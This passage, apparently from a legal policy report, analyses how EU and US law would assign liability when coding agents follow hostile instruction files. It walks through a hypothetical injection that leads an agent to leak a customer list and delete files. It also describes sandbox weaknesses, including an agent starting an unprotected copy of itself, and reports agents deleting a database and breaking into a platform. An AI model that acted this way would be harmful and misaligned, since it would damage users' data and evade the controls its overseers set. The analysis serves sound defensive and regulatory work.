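The file itself is harder to classify. The Act defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code", and a page of English advice is not code in the ordinary sense, even though an agent may act on it as if it were. This seldom matters in practice, because most people who share such files do so for free and outside any business. The Act is more likely to affect the tool that loads the file.

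### Who counts as the manufacturer

The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. Cursor is therefore the manufacturer of its editor, whichever company's model the user selects. A deployer doesn't become a manufacturer by editing a configuration file. But if the ferry firm substantially modified an agent tool and supplied it to other companies, it would take on a manufacturer's duties for the part it changed, or for the whole product if the change affected the whole product's security.

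The Act treats open-source software more leniently, but only if nobody makes money from it. Codex and Gemini CLI are open source, but both give customers access to their makers' paid services. The Act treats an intention to earn money that way as a sign of commercial activity, so OpenAI and Google are very probably manufacturers even though they publish the code.

The Act also creates the role of open-source software steward, for organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some attacks. The foundation that hosts MCP would probably qualify as the steward of the development kits.

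| Party | Probable position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Anthropic for Claude Code, OpenAI for Codex, Cursor for its editor | Manufacturer, with all the duties and fines |
| The foundation behind MCP's development kits | Steward, with lighter duties and no fines |
| A stranger who sends a fix to someone else's open-source project | No duties |
| The ferry firm, using an agent for its own work | No duties |
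| A website that merely hosts open-source projects | No duties for the hosting |

This European Union law places nearly all the responsibility on the tool vendor. The stranger who added a sentence to Tom's instruction file has no obligations under it, but may have broken a criminal law.

### Which parts the vendor must check

A manufacturer must exercise due diligence over every third-party component it builds into its product, including free components whose authors have no duties of their own. Depending on the risk, that can mean checking a component's history of security updates, searching public vulnerability lists or running extra tests. If the manufacturer finds a vulnerability, it must tell the component's maintainer, fix the problem in its own product and share any fix it has written.

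The Act largely addresses OX Security's complaint about MCP, though not through the single fix to the development kits that OX wanted. A company that sells an installed product built on a kit must make sure the kit does not compromise the product, and cannot excuse itself by blaming the kit's maintainers. Two hundred companies may then do the same work separately, although the duty to share fixes should spare some of them.

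The duty to check components probably doesn't apply to a helper program named in a project's settings file, because the vendor never chose it and did not build it into the tool. But the vendor did build the feature that starts such programs, and must consider how people will use that feature when it assesses the product's risks.

### What a secure default has to cover

Annex I of the Act, which lists the security requirements, requires a product to reach the market "with a secure by default configuration" and the user to be able to reset it to its original state. The Act doesn't define a secure default further. According to Sorena's *Secure by default*, the Commission's examples include switching off outdated encryption methods. Sorena adds that the default must be secure for the way people are meant and expected to use the product, but needn't be locked down as tightly as possible.

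Some other requirements in the list fit agents better than the general phrase does. A product must protect commands, programs and configuration against changes "not authorised by the user". Codex made that kind of change when it rewrote settings for the whole computer because of a file that nobody had knowingly put in the Downloads folder. A product must also limit the ways an attacker can get in and reduce the damage if one does. A sandbox is an obvious way to reduce the damage, though the Act doesn't mention sandboxes.

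All of this depends on the risk assessment that each manufacturer must carry out. The assessment must consider the product's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable use, which the Act defines as use likely to result from foreseeable human behaviour. A vendor therefore cannot assume that customers read every settings file. Forever Security says people regularly start agents in their Downloads folder, and after that report a vendor would struggle to call the habit unforeseeable.

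The Act distinguishes foreseeable use from foreseeable *misuse*, which goes against the product's intended purpose. The security requirements in Annex I apply under conditions that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, while for misuse the Act specifically requires a warning about significant risks. Vendors will therefore prefer to call risky behaviour misuse. Suppose Ines opens a supplier's unfamiliar project to have her agent inspect it. Anthropic could argue that this is misuse because its prompt reserves the tool for projects that users created or trust. But under the Act, a product's intended purpose depends partly on its advertising, so a vendor that promotes its agent as a way to understand unfamiliar code can hardly call such an inspection misuse.

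### Whether a preselected yes complies

Suppose a market surveillance authority, one of the national bodies that enforce the Act, examines Claude Code's trust prompt as it was in May 2026. The prompt had "yes" preselected and no mention of the helper programs that choosing it would start.

Anthropic could make a decent case that this complies. The tool is designed to run nothing from the project until the user answers, so it is protected by default and the user must act to change that. The rule on configuration covers only unauthorised changes, and the user has just authorised these. The Act requires security appropriate to the risk and has no rule about which answer a vendor may highlight. According to one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), a manufacturer may also sometimes handle a risk by limiting a product to trusted environments or by informing users.

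A critic would reply that this recital concerns requirements that do not apply to a product, for instance because they are incompatible with its nature. A safer default is compatible with a coding agent, since Anthropic preselected "No, exit" in its red warning about skipping permission questions. Another recital allows manufacturers to depart from the requirements only for a tailor-made product, when a particular business customer has explicitly agreed, and Claude Code is a mass-market product. On this reading, the highlighted answer is part of the default configuration because it determines what happens to a user who does as little as possible.

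The critic and Anthropic would also disagree about authorisation, much as they do about consent. The critic would say that users cannot authorise a program they don't know about, while Anthropic would say that users who approve a folder also approve whatever colleagues later put in it.

Preselecting yes would probably not make the prompt unlawful on its own. A prompt that listed each program and what it could access would leave the user reasonably well informed, even with yes preselected. The critic has the better argument about the actual prompt, which preselected yes without identifying the programs or limiting their access. Cursor's desktop editor would be even harder to defend if it kept its trust prompt off by default, because users would not have been asked to authorise anything.

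The Act requires outside assessment for some sensitive products, such as firewalls, but its lists don't include coding agents, so their makers may assess their own products. Anthropic would therefore be the first to judge whether its own prompt complies. An authority can disagree later, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act's wording means.

### Reports, deadlines and fines

The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. A product already on the market by then is exempt from them unless its maker later modifies it substantially, for instance by adding a feature that makes an attack more likely. Coding agents gain features so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long.

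The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. They also cover products that were already on sale (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026*, 2026). A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines also apply to severe security incidents.

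Most of the findings in the disputes over agents would not trigger these duties, because researchers made them in tests and no criminal had used them. The file that Forever Security described in October 2026 is a possible exception, since an apparent attacker had used it on a customer's machine. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw", which is broader than a programming error, so an agent's tendency to follow a stranger's file could well be a susceptibility, even though Forever thought there was nothing to patch. If so, the vendor's 24 hours began when it became aware of the attack. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) explains that the Commission considers a vendor aware only once an initial assessment has reached a reasonable degree of certainty. That gives a vendor some time to investigate,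 but may also let it stall.

The broad definition will matter more from December 2027, when manufacturers may no longer put products on the market with *known* exploitable vulnerabilities. A vendor that closed a researcher's report as "working as designed" will find it hard to deny knowing about the behaviour. It can still argue that the behaviour is not a vulnerability, but it can't settle the question by citing its own threat model.

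Manufacturers will also have to fix vulnerabilities without delay and, once an update is available, publish information about what they fixed. They can postpone publication in justified cases to give users time to update. In July 2026, Cursor repaired a flaw without publishing an advisory. If it did the same in 2028, it would probably be breaking the law.

A company that breaks the security requirements or the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €600 million, so one with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €50 million. Authorities cannot fine small firms for missing the 24-hour deadline. People who lose data or money receive nothing from the fines and have to rely on liability law for compensation.

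### Guidance that does not yet mention agents

The Commission published its guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. It runs to more than 80 pages and, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*, uses 67 examples to explain subjects including remote processing, open-source software and substantial modification. Neither TechInformed nor cyberresilienceact.eu lists AI agents among the guidance's subjects. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects authorities to use it to interpret the rules consistently.

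Vendors also lack a technical standard to follow. Under the Act, a product is presumed to comply if it meets a harmonised standard, a technical specification that the EU has formally recognised. By late July 2026 the EU had recognised none for this purpose, although several drafts for particular products were well advanced. Until it does, vendors have to decide for themselves what counts as a secure default for an agent and be ready to defend that decision.

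The European Commission (2026) doesn't seem to think that agents need a separate security law. In a July 2026 press release, it described the existing legal framework as fit to address cybersecurity in the age of AI, citing the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act.

### When the AI Act turns a deployer into a provider

The EU's AI Act also divides duties between the company that supplies an AI system, which it calls the provider, and the deployer that uses it. Most of those duties apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 25, a deployer takes over the provider's duties in three situations:

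- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Editing a configuration file will rarely do this. If Ines adds a note about running tests, or Tom grants a permission, the agent is still a programming tool. Vendors also supply these files for users to edit, and a change that the provider planned for in its original assessment is not a substantial modification.

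A file could matter only in the third situation. Suppose the ferry firm rewrites its instruction file so that the agent ranks applicants for crew jobs. Recruitment is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the firm might become the provider of a high-risk system by changing a few paragraphs. It would then need risk management, records and human oversight, a heavy burden for a firm of eight people. The new purpose would cause the change in status, so the result would be the same if somebody typed the request each morning instead. The file would, however, be good evidence of what the firm intended.

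Most coding agents are outside the AI Act's high-risk rules because writing software is not on the list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European Commission says in its published answers on the Act that agents are not a separate legal category, and that the high-risk duties apply to an agent only if it meets the same test as any other AI system. When the Commission proposed the law, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

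The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Separate rules already apply to the developers of general-purpose models. Developers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also manage risks from the models' autonomy and their use in agents. These rules could apply to Anthropic or OpenAI as model developers, but they don't set a default for what an agent tool may load from a folder.

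## Who pays for the damage under European and American law

No court seems to have ruled on who must pay for harm done through an agent's configuration file, and no reported lawsuit is about one. Lawyers would have to argue from general liability rules, and the result would depend heavily on what was lost and who brought the claim.

Suppose Marta, a freelance web designer, downloads a template from a forum and asks her coding agent to adapt it for a client, a small shop. A stranger has added a hostile sentence to the template's instruction file. The agent follows it, sends the shop's customer list to an outside address and deletes several folders on Marta's laptop. One holds work files and another holds her only copies of family photos. A recovery firm charges her €1,500 and saves half the photos. The shop ends its €20,000 contract with her, and nobody can find the stranger.

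### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people for some kinds of damage caused by defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May from 9 December. A 1985 directive still governs older products. Vendors update coding agents constantly, and it is unclear which updates would make a tool first sold in 2025 count as a new product, though a major change to what the tool does probably would.

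Member states have until 9 December to write the Directive into their own law. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. In Germany, where Marta lives, parliament then scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The law passed and applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Some other states will very probably be late. People there cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company, although their courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

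The EU Product Liability Directive now treats software as a product in its own right. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) states that this includes software as a service and AI systems, so the directive covers an agent that runs entirely on the vendor's servers even if the agent falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

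Marta would claim against the tool vendor as manufacturer. If another company developed the model, the model is probably a component of the tool, which would make the vendor liable for its defects too. A Cursor user could therefore claim the full amount from Cursor without working out whether the editor or the model should have caught the attack, and Cursor could then claim against the model's developer. If the vendor is outside the EU, Marta can also claim against its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

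The template's instruction file is probably not a product. BVMed's *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a presentation from the German medical technology association, explains that the government's draft law excluded bare source code and the mere content of digital files, such as e-books. A page of instructions in ordinary prose looks much more like an e-book than a program. The stranger may still be liable under ordinary German law, but that doesn't help Marta while nobody knows who the stranger is.

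### Whether the agent was defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers all the circumstances, including how the vendor presents the product, how people can be expected to use it, what other products it will work with and which cybersecurity requirements apply.

The vendor would argue that agents are meant to follow instruction files and that it told users to open only projects they trust. Marta would answer that an agent adapting a web template should not touch family photos, whatever the template contains. Her argument about the photos is stronger than the vendor's, because the vendor could have confined the agent to the project folder without making it worse at the task, and some tools do this by default. Her argument about the customer list is weaker, since she had put the list in the project for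 the agent to use.

A vendor's later improvement does not on its own prove that the earlier version was defective. But the vendor has little chance of successfully arguing that the defect arose after the sale, because that defence does not cover defects caused by software, or by a missing safety update, within the manufacturer's control. A vendor that can still send updates has that control. Another defence protects manufacturers from liability for dangers that nobody could have discovered at the time, but researchers have written publicly about prompt injection since 2022.

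The Directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once Marta has made her claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the vendor refuses. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage. The Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements could count as such requirements from December 2027.

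If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the damage, the claimant need only show that the defect or link is likely. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for this rule, which might conflict with the Directive. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

They may not help Marta much, though. If her records show the agent reading the file and then deleting the photos, nobody will dispute what happened. The two sides will disagree about how much safety she was entitled to expect, which is largely a value judgement. Disclosure could still help if it reveals that researchers had warned the vendor about similar attacks.

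### The stranger's part and Marta's own

When a defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the manufacturer remains liable for all of it, so the vendor cannot reduce what it owes by blaming the third party. This matters a great deal for configuration files because most of the disputes involve an attacker.

Marta's own fault can reduce or even cancel her compensation. A court might blame her for ignoring a safety update or switching off every approval prompt, and perhaps for keeping no copy of the photos. If it put a third of the blame on her, she would recover €1,000 of the €1,500. If some of the photos belonged to her husband, her carelessness would not reduce his claim unless he was legally responsible for her conduct. After paying him, the vendor might ask Marta to contribute under national law.

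The vendor might also argue that she changed the product by adding the template. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into commercial use, takes on the manufacturer's liability. But, as under the AI Act, a change that the vendor planned for probably doesn't count as a substantial modification, and vendors design agents to load such files. A company that removed an agent's sandbox and sold the result would be much more likely to take on that liability.

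Nor can the vendor rely on its terms of service, because contracts cannot limit or exclude liability under the Directive.

### Why most work data is left out

The Directive covers the destruction or corruption of data only if the data is not used professionally, so it excludes most of what Marta lost.

| Loss | Covered by the Directive? | Another possible route |
|---|---|---|
| Family photos | Yes, at least the cost of recovering them | None needed |
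| Marta's deleted work files | No, because she used them for work | A contract claim against the vendor |
| The shop's leaked customer list | No, because it is business data and the stranger copied it without destroying it | Data protection claims by the customers |
| Marta's lost contract | No, because it did not result from a covered loss | A contract claim against the vendor |

The shop cannot claim in any case, because the Directive compensates only natural persons. Pliauskaite also lists breaches of personal data as excluded.

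The rule is stricter for data than for physical property. If the agent had ruined Marta's laptop, she could claim for it even though she also used it for work, because the Directive excludes only property used *exclusively* for professional purposes. Data loses protection if it is used for work at all, so she could not claim for a family photo that she had also put in her business portfolio. According to the Directive's introductory recitals, this is meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. But people use coding agents mostly for work, so the new law will not cover most of the harm these agents cause. PocketOS, the company whose live database an agent deleted, could not have claimed for its data under the Directive.

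Marta may get very little compensation even for the photos. Whether she can claim for losses with no market price depends on national law, and German law generally doesn't compensate sentimental value. She would probably get back the recovery firm's fee but little or nothing for the photos it could not save. If she could have restored everything from a free backup, she might have no material loss.

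People on the customer list could claim under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. They would normally claim against the shop, which held their data, and perhaps Marta, who handled it for the shop. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that fear of misuse can count as damage, and that a hacker's involvement does not by itself excuse whoever held the data. Marta or the shop might then try to recover the cost from the tool vendor under a contract. The Directive's ban on liability limits wouldn't apply to that claim.

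The AI Liability Directive, a second law that the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, might have helped the shop. It would have made it easier, under certain conditions, to prove that a defendant's fault led to an AI system's harmful output, and it was not limited to private data. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That is a weak answer for Marta's client because the AI Act gives victims no right to compensation.

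### What Marta could claim in America

Suppose instead that Marta lives in California and her losses are in dollars. American liability law is mostly state law. She would probably combine claims for negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

Negligence is a lack of reasonable care that causes harm. Under a test that the federal judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a party is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm. In the earlier hypothetical example of 10,000 users, a safer default cost $250,000 a year and prevented $400,000 in losses, so a vendor who left it out would fail the test, though a real court would have much less reliable figures.

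To prove that a design is defective, a claimant in many states must show that there was a reasonable alternative design. Marta could point to a rival agent that keeps to the project folder by default. California also lets claimants argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or require the maker to justify the risks of its design.

Her claim about warnings would be harder to win, because vendors' manuals do discuss prompt injection, though she could argue that a page in a manual does not reach ordinary users. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), a warning also doesn't excuse an unsafe design if a safer one was reasonably available.

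The same Restatement defines a product mainly as a tangible object, and courts still disagree about software. McCarty (2026) observes in *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI* that software as a service has typically faced less liability than products have. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. The court held that the book's ideas were not a product but suggested that software might be one.

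In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal judge let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

For an agent, that distinction separates the vendor's default settings from the sentence the stranger wrote. Marta should therefore base her case on the missing sandbox and approval request. If she based it on the text the model produced, the vendor could argue that her complaint was about words.

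She also faces the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence and product liability claims for purely financial losses. Her lost contract and much of what the leak cost the shop are losses of this kind. Courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property, so even a claim for the photos is uncertain. Europe's Directive settles that question in her favour.

### How an attacker affects an American claim

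An attacker's crime can break the legal link between a vendor's carelessness and the harm, but usually not if the crime was foreseeable. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a third party's act does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because that act was likely. A vendor that had published advice on prompt injection, or received researchers' reports about it, would struggle to argue that Marta's attack was unforeseeable.

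The attacker's share of the fault can still reduce what the vendor pays. Suppose a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the attacker, 30% to the vendor and 10% to Marta. In some states the vendor would owe only its own 30%, and Marta would have to find the attacker to collect the other 60%. In California the vendor could owe 90% of her economic losses. In a few states she would recover nothing, because they bar claims by anyone even slightly at fault.

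### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) became law in October and took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

A legislative analysis gave the example of an AI system that misdiagnoses a patient or generates defamatory content. A defendant might claim not to be responsible because the system acted independently. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, labour unions supported the bill, while the technology industry group TechNet and the state's chamber of commerce opposed it.

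California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls its prohibition "narrow but targeted". The vendor in Marta's case could still blame the stranger for writing the sentence and Marta for opening the template, but it could not defend itself merely by saying that the agent had acted alone.

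The ban also applies to Marta, because she used the agent. If the shop sues her over the leaked list, she cannot defend herself by saying the agent acted autonomously. Someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, who claimed not to know why the agent "decided" to attack a stranger, could not use that defense either. AB 316 therefore stops both users and vendors from shifting responsibility to an agent, which cannot pay damages, but it does little to shift responsibility from users to vendors.

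### What the vendors' contracts say

In America, Marta's claim against the vendor may depend more on its terms of service than on any of these rules. In late 2025, the terms of the four main vendors, Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor and GitHub, all left it to users to check what the AI produced. Marta could have checked the finished web page, but she couldn't have checked the deletion of her photos beforehand if the agent didn't ask her first.

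OpenAI's standard terms limited its liability to $100 or the fees for the previous twelve months, whichever was higher. Anthropic's consumer terms used six months of fees instead. On a $20 monthly subscription, Marta could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic of her $21,500 in losses. Cursor had a similar limit. GitHub's general terms excluded liability for lost data and lost profits.

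Vendors promise their business customers some protection, usually through an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's legal costs and losses. These indemnities mainly cover claims that the product or its output infringes intellectual property, so they would not help Marta if the shop sued her over its customer list. OpenAI's standard terms required business users to indemnify OpenAI against claims by others arising from their use of the service, which could leave a freelancer paying OpenAI's legal costs and losses as well as her own.

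American courts often enforce such limits, though California does not let a company use them to escape liability for fraud or deliberate injury. The terms bind only people who agreed to them, so they do not limit claims by Marta's husband or the shop's customers. In Germany, the terms could not limit Marta's claim under the Directive for the photos, but they might limit her claims for her work files and the lost contract, if German rules on unfair terms allow it.

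### The AI LEAD Act and other federal bills

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would remove several of Marta's difficulties. It would treat every AI system as a product and make its developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises. The developer would also be liable for unreasonably dangerous defects, even if it had taken all possible care.

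The bill also defines harm to include financial and reputational injury, so the lost contract would count. It would ban terms that unreasonably limit liability, which might end the $100 limits. However, it lists individuals but not companies among those who may sue, even though its headings refer to harm to businesses. The shop might therefore have no claim under the bill.

A deployer would take on a developer's liability only by intentionally misusing the system or substantially modifying it. A substantial modification must be a deliberate change that alters the product's purpose, function, design or use, and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Marta did not deliberately add the hostile sentence, and developers expect people to add instruction files. But if the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, she could be liable in its place. This might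 matter for agents built by small projects or foreign companies.

The bill gained two more sponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, and was still in committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. Congress now looks very unlikely to pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, when it would lapse. Even if it passed, it would replace state law only where the two conflict, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains.

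Other proposals followed in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make both developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A House bill, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), which could help the shop more than Marta.

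The White House and much of Hawley's own party disagree with his position, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, such a law could give Marta a new argument but stop her from relying on AB 316.

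### Dividing liability by how person and agent worked together

Most of these rules treat the agent as a product. *Acting with AI* (Yao, June 2026) proposes that courts should also examine how the person and the agent planned their work together. The idea draws on philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains shared action through plans that fit together and adjust to each other. Yao claims only that agents imitate shared planning well enough for people to rely on it, not that an AI really shares a person's plans. Under this approach, each kind of interaction has a counterpart in existing American law.

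| How they worked | Closest existing relationship | Who would mainly be liable |
|---|---|---|
| The person controls every step | A person using a tool | The toolmaker, if the tool was defective |
| The person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means | A client and an independent contractor | The developer or deployer, for a risky step that the user had not approved |
| The agent advises and the person acts | A professional and a consultant | The person, unless the system hid its uncertainty |
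| The agent drifts away from the person's goal | An employee who abandons the job for private business | The developer, under strict product liability |

Under Yao's scheme, a court would classify each harmful step separately, using the log of what the person asked and what the agent did. It would ask whether the person had set a goal, whether the step was a means to that goal, and whether the agent had permission. It would also ask whether the step was risky enough to need confirmation, for instance because it was irreversible or affected other people. Deleting family photos has nothing to do with adapting a web template, so the court would probably treat it as drift and hold the developer liable.

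Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which an agent would ask before risky steps, disclose its uncertainty, check regularly that it was still pursuing the user's goal and keep logs that nobody could secretly alter. A user who knowingly switched to an autonomous mode might bear more of the loss, but would not have agreed to everything the agent then did. Yao treats consent more carefully than Anthropic, whose view is that accepting the trust prompt covers a project's whole configuration.

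Yao acknowledges that courts have not tested the scheme, and that the companies most likely to be sued often control the logs. To address this, Yao proposes holding missing or unreliable logs against whoever was responsible for keeping them. This is fair to a large vendor with its own servers, but it could be unfair to Marta if the logs were on her laptop and the agent deleted them along with the photos.

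Configuration files create a bigger difficulty because an attacker can plant instructions in them, which happens in none of the four cases Yao works through. A tool may label an instruction file's text as the user's, so a log might make it look as if Marta herself had asked for the customer list to be sent away. A court would have to find out who wrote the file and how it reached her, and her conversation with the agent may not record either.

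The comparison with a contractor also leaves out the person who would normally pay. A victim can sue a human contractor, but an agent has no money and cannot be sued, so Yao passes the liability to the company that built or deployed it. That may well be right, but the law usually makes a toolmaker pay for a contractor's mistakes only if the tool was defective. Marta would still have to prove that a reasonable vendor would have kept the agent away from her photos.

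## Proposals to require sandboxing and other safe defaults for agents

Marta would have an easier case if a law required vendors to confine an agent to its project folder, because she could point to the rule instead of proving what a reasonable vendor would do. The secure-default laws described earlier use general terms, and none mentions a sandbox. Governments and researchers have proposed more specific duties for vendors of agents, but hardly any of these are binding. Some vendors have turned on a sandbox for everyone, while others have left the choice to the user.

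### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox limits the files, programs and network addresses available to each command the agent runs and to anything that command starts. Zed's *Sandboxing*, the manual for a code editor with its own agent, explains that the operating system blocks attempts to exceed these limits. A hostile sentence in AGENTS.md may still cause the model to run a harmful command, but it can't give that command access to anything outside the sandbox's limits.

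According to Anthropic, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It cannot connect to the network directly, and a relay program outside the sandbox checks each address against a list of permitted sites. That list starts empty, so Claude Code normally asks the user the first time a command needs a new site.

The sandbox also stops commands from changing the settings files that Claude Code will load later. Codex protects its own settings folder similarly, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Neither company lists the project's CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md among the protected files, presumably because people often ask agents to edit them. A sandboxed command can therefore still add an instruction to these files for the agent to read in its next session.

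A sandbox's limits on file access and network access depend on each other. By default, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords. This is tolerable only if the commands can't send what they read to an unknown address.

A sandbox like this would have saved Marta's family photos, which were outside the project. It would also have stopped her agent's commands from sending the shop's customer list to a stranger's address unless someone had approved it. It might have helped PocketOS too, whose deleted database was hosted by Railway. Cursor's *Run Modes* lists the sites that sandboxed commands can reach by default, and Railway is not among them. Under the current design, the deletion request would have gone to a classifier, a small AI model that judges whether a command is safe. Cursor acknowledges that the classifier makes mistakes.

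### What gets past a sandbox

If an agent writes harmful code into the project, as in NVIDIA's test, and the user later runs the program in an ordinary terminal, that code runs with the user's full access.

A sandbox also can't distinguish harmful from harmless uses of a channel that has to stay open, such as MJ Rathbun's blog. Lists of permitted sites have a similar weakness. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad site such as github.com can create a way to steal data, and Cursor's default list includes github.com.

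Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, the kind a person could type in a terminal. Helper programs named in a project's settings run outside it, with the user's full access. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* attack used such a program, so turning on the sandbox would not have stopped it. To stop it, the user would have to run Claude Code itself inside a container or virtual machine. The gap is a design choice, since GitHub's Copilot can run local helper programs inside its sandbox.

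An agent may also be able to leave its sandbox, as Codex did in Forever Security's test by starting an unprotected copy of itself. Claude Code allows this by design, since the model may ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. Claude Code normally checks with the user first, but a standing permission for the command also covers the rerun. If Ines once told Claude Code not to ask again about a command, that command can later run outside the sandbox without her seeing anything.

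In July 2026, researchers reported weaknesses in the sandboxes of several coding agents. The AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, concludes that nobody should rely on sandboxes as an impermeable barrier. Its researchers altered a third-party library's documentation to recommend a security script that started a hostile program, then asked Claude Code and Codex to check the library for security problems. Both agents ran the script, in modes where an AI model approves most commands on the user's behalf. The attack needed no configuration file, so rules covering only those files would not have applied.

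The institute argues that a hostile program running inside a sandbox can look for a way out, and it cites two published flaws in Claude Code's sandbox. But its researchers did not try to escape from a sandbox, and they say only that the attack succeeded "numerous times", without giving a rate. They have good evidence that ordinary documentation can fool an agent, but much less that sandboxing is futile, because an attacker still has to find a flaw in the sandbox to get out.

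### Which tools sandbox by default

In late 2026, two of the five main coding tools sandboxed commands without the user having to ask.

| Tool | On by default? | Network access inside the sandbox | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Yes | Blocked until the user allows it | The user, unless an organisation requires the sandbox |
| Cursor | Yes, for shell commands where possible | Common developer sites allowed | The user, unless team administrators remove that choice |
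| Claude Code | No | Each new site normally needs approval | The user, unless an organisation requires the sandbox |
| Gemini CLI | No | Open in the standard Mac profile | The user |
| Copilot | No | Open in the command-line tool | The user, unless an enterprise requires the sandbox |

The Codex row relies on OpenAI's documentation from June, but Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* described the same standard behaviour in November. Cursor began recommending its sandboxed mode as the default on 29 May. GitHub (2026) released a preview of Copilot's local sandbox on 2 June, but users still had to turn it on themselves in November, according to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*. An enterprise can require the sandbox, but its policy may still let a user leave it for one session. Copilot in Visual Studio Code has a separate sandbox, which Microsoft's *AI settings reference* also lists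 as off by default.

Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes several kinds of sandbox that users can enable. Most individuals can no longer use Gemini CLI, however. According to *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, Google stopped serving them on 18 June 2026 and directs them to its Antigravity products. Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* shows that successor with its sandbox off too, though the tool asks before running commands.

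Most tools without a default sandbox still ask the user before taking risky actions. But a sandbox may not run even when the user turns it on. Claude Code has no sandbox for programs running directly on Windows. On other systems, if a required component is missing, it continues without the sandbox unless the user has configured it to stop.

A project's files can also weaken the sandbox. In Cursor, a project's sandbox settings take priority over the user's own, so whoever controls the project can add permitted sites, within limits set by Cursor and by team administrators. Claude Code accepts some exceptions from a project unless someone has made the sandbox compulsory. Before version 2.1.285, a project could also re-enable a way out of the sandbox that the user had disabled in their general settings. A sandbox gives poor protection against strangers' files if those files can loosen it, so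 any duty to provide one would also have to cover changes made by project files.

### Who proposes what

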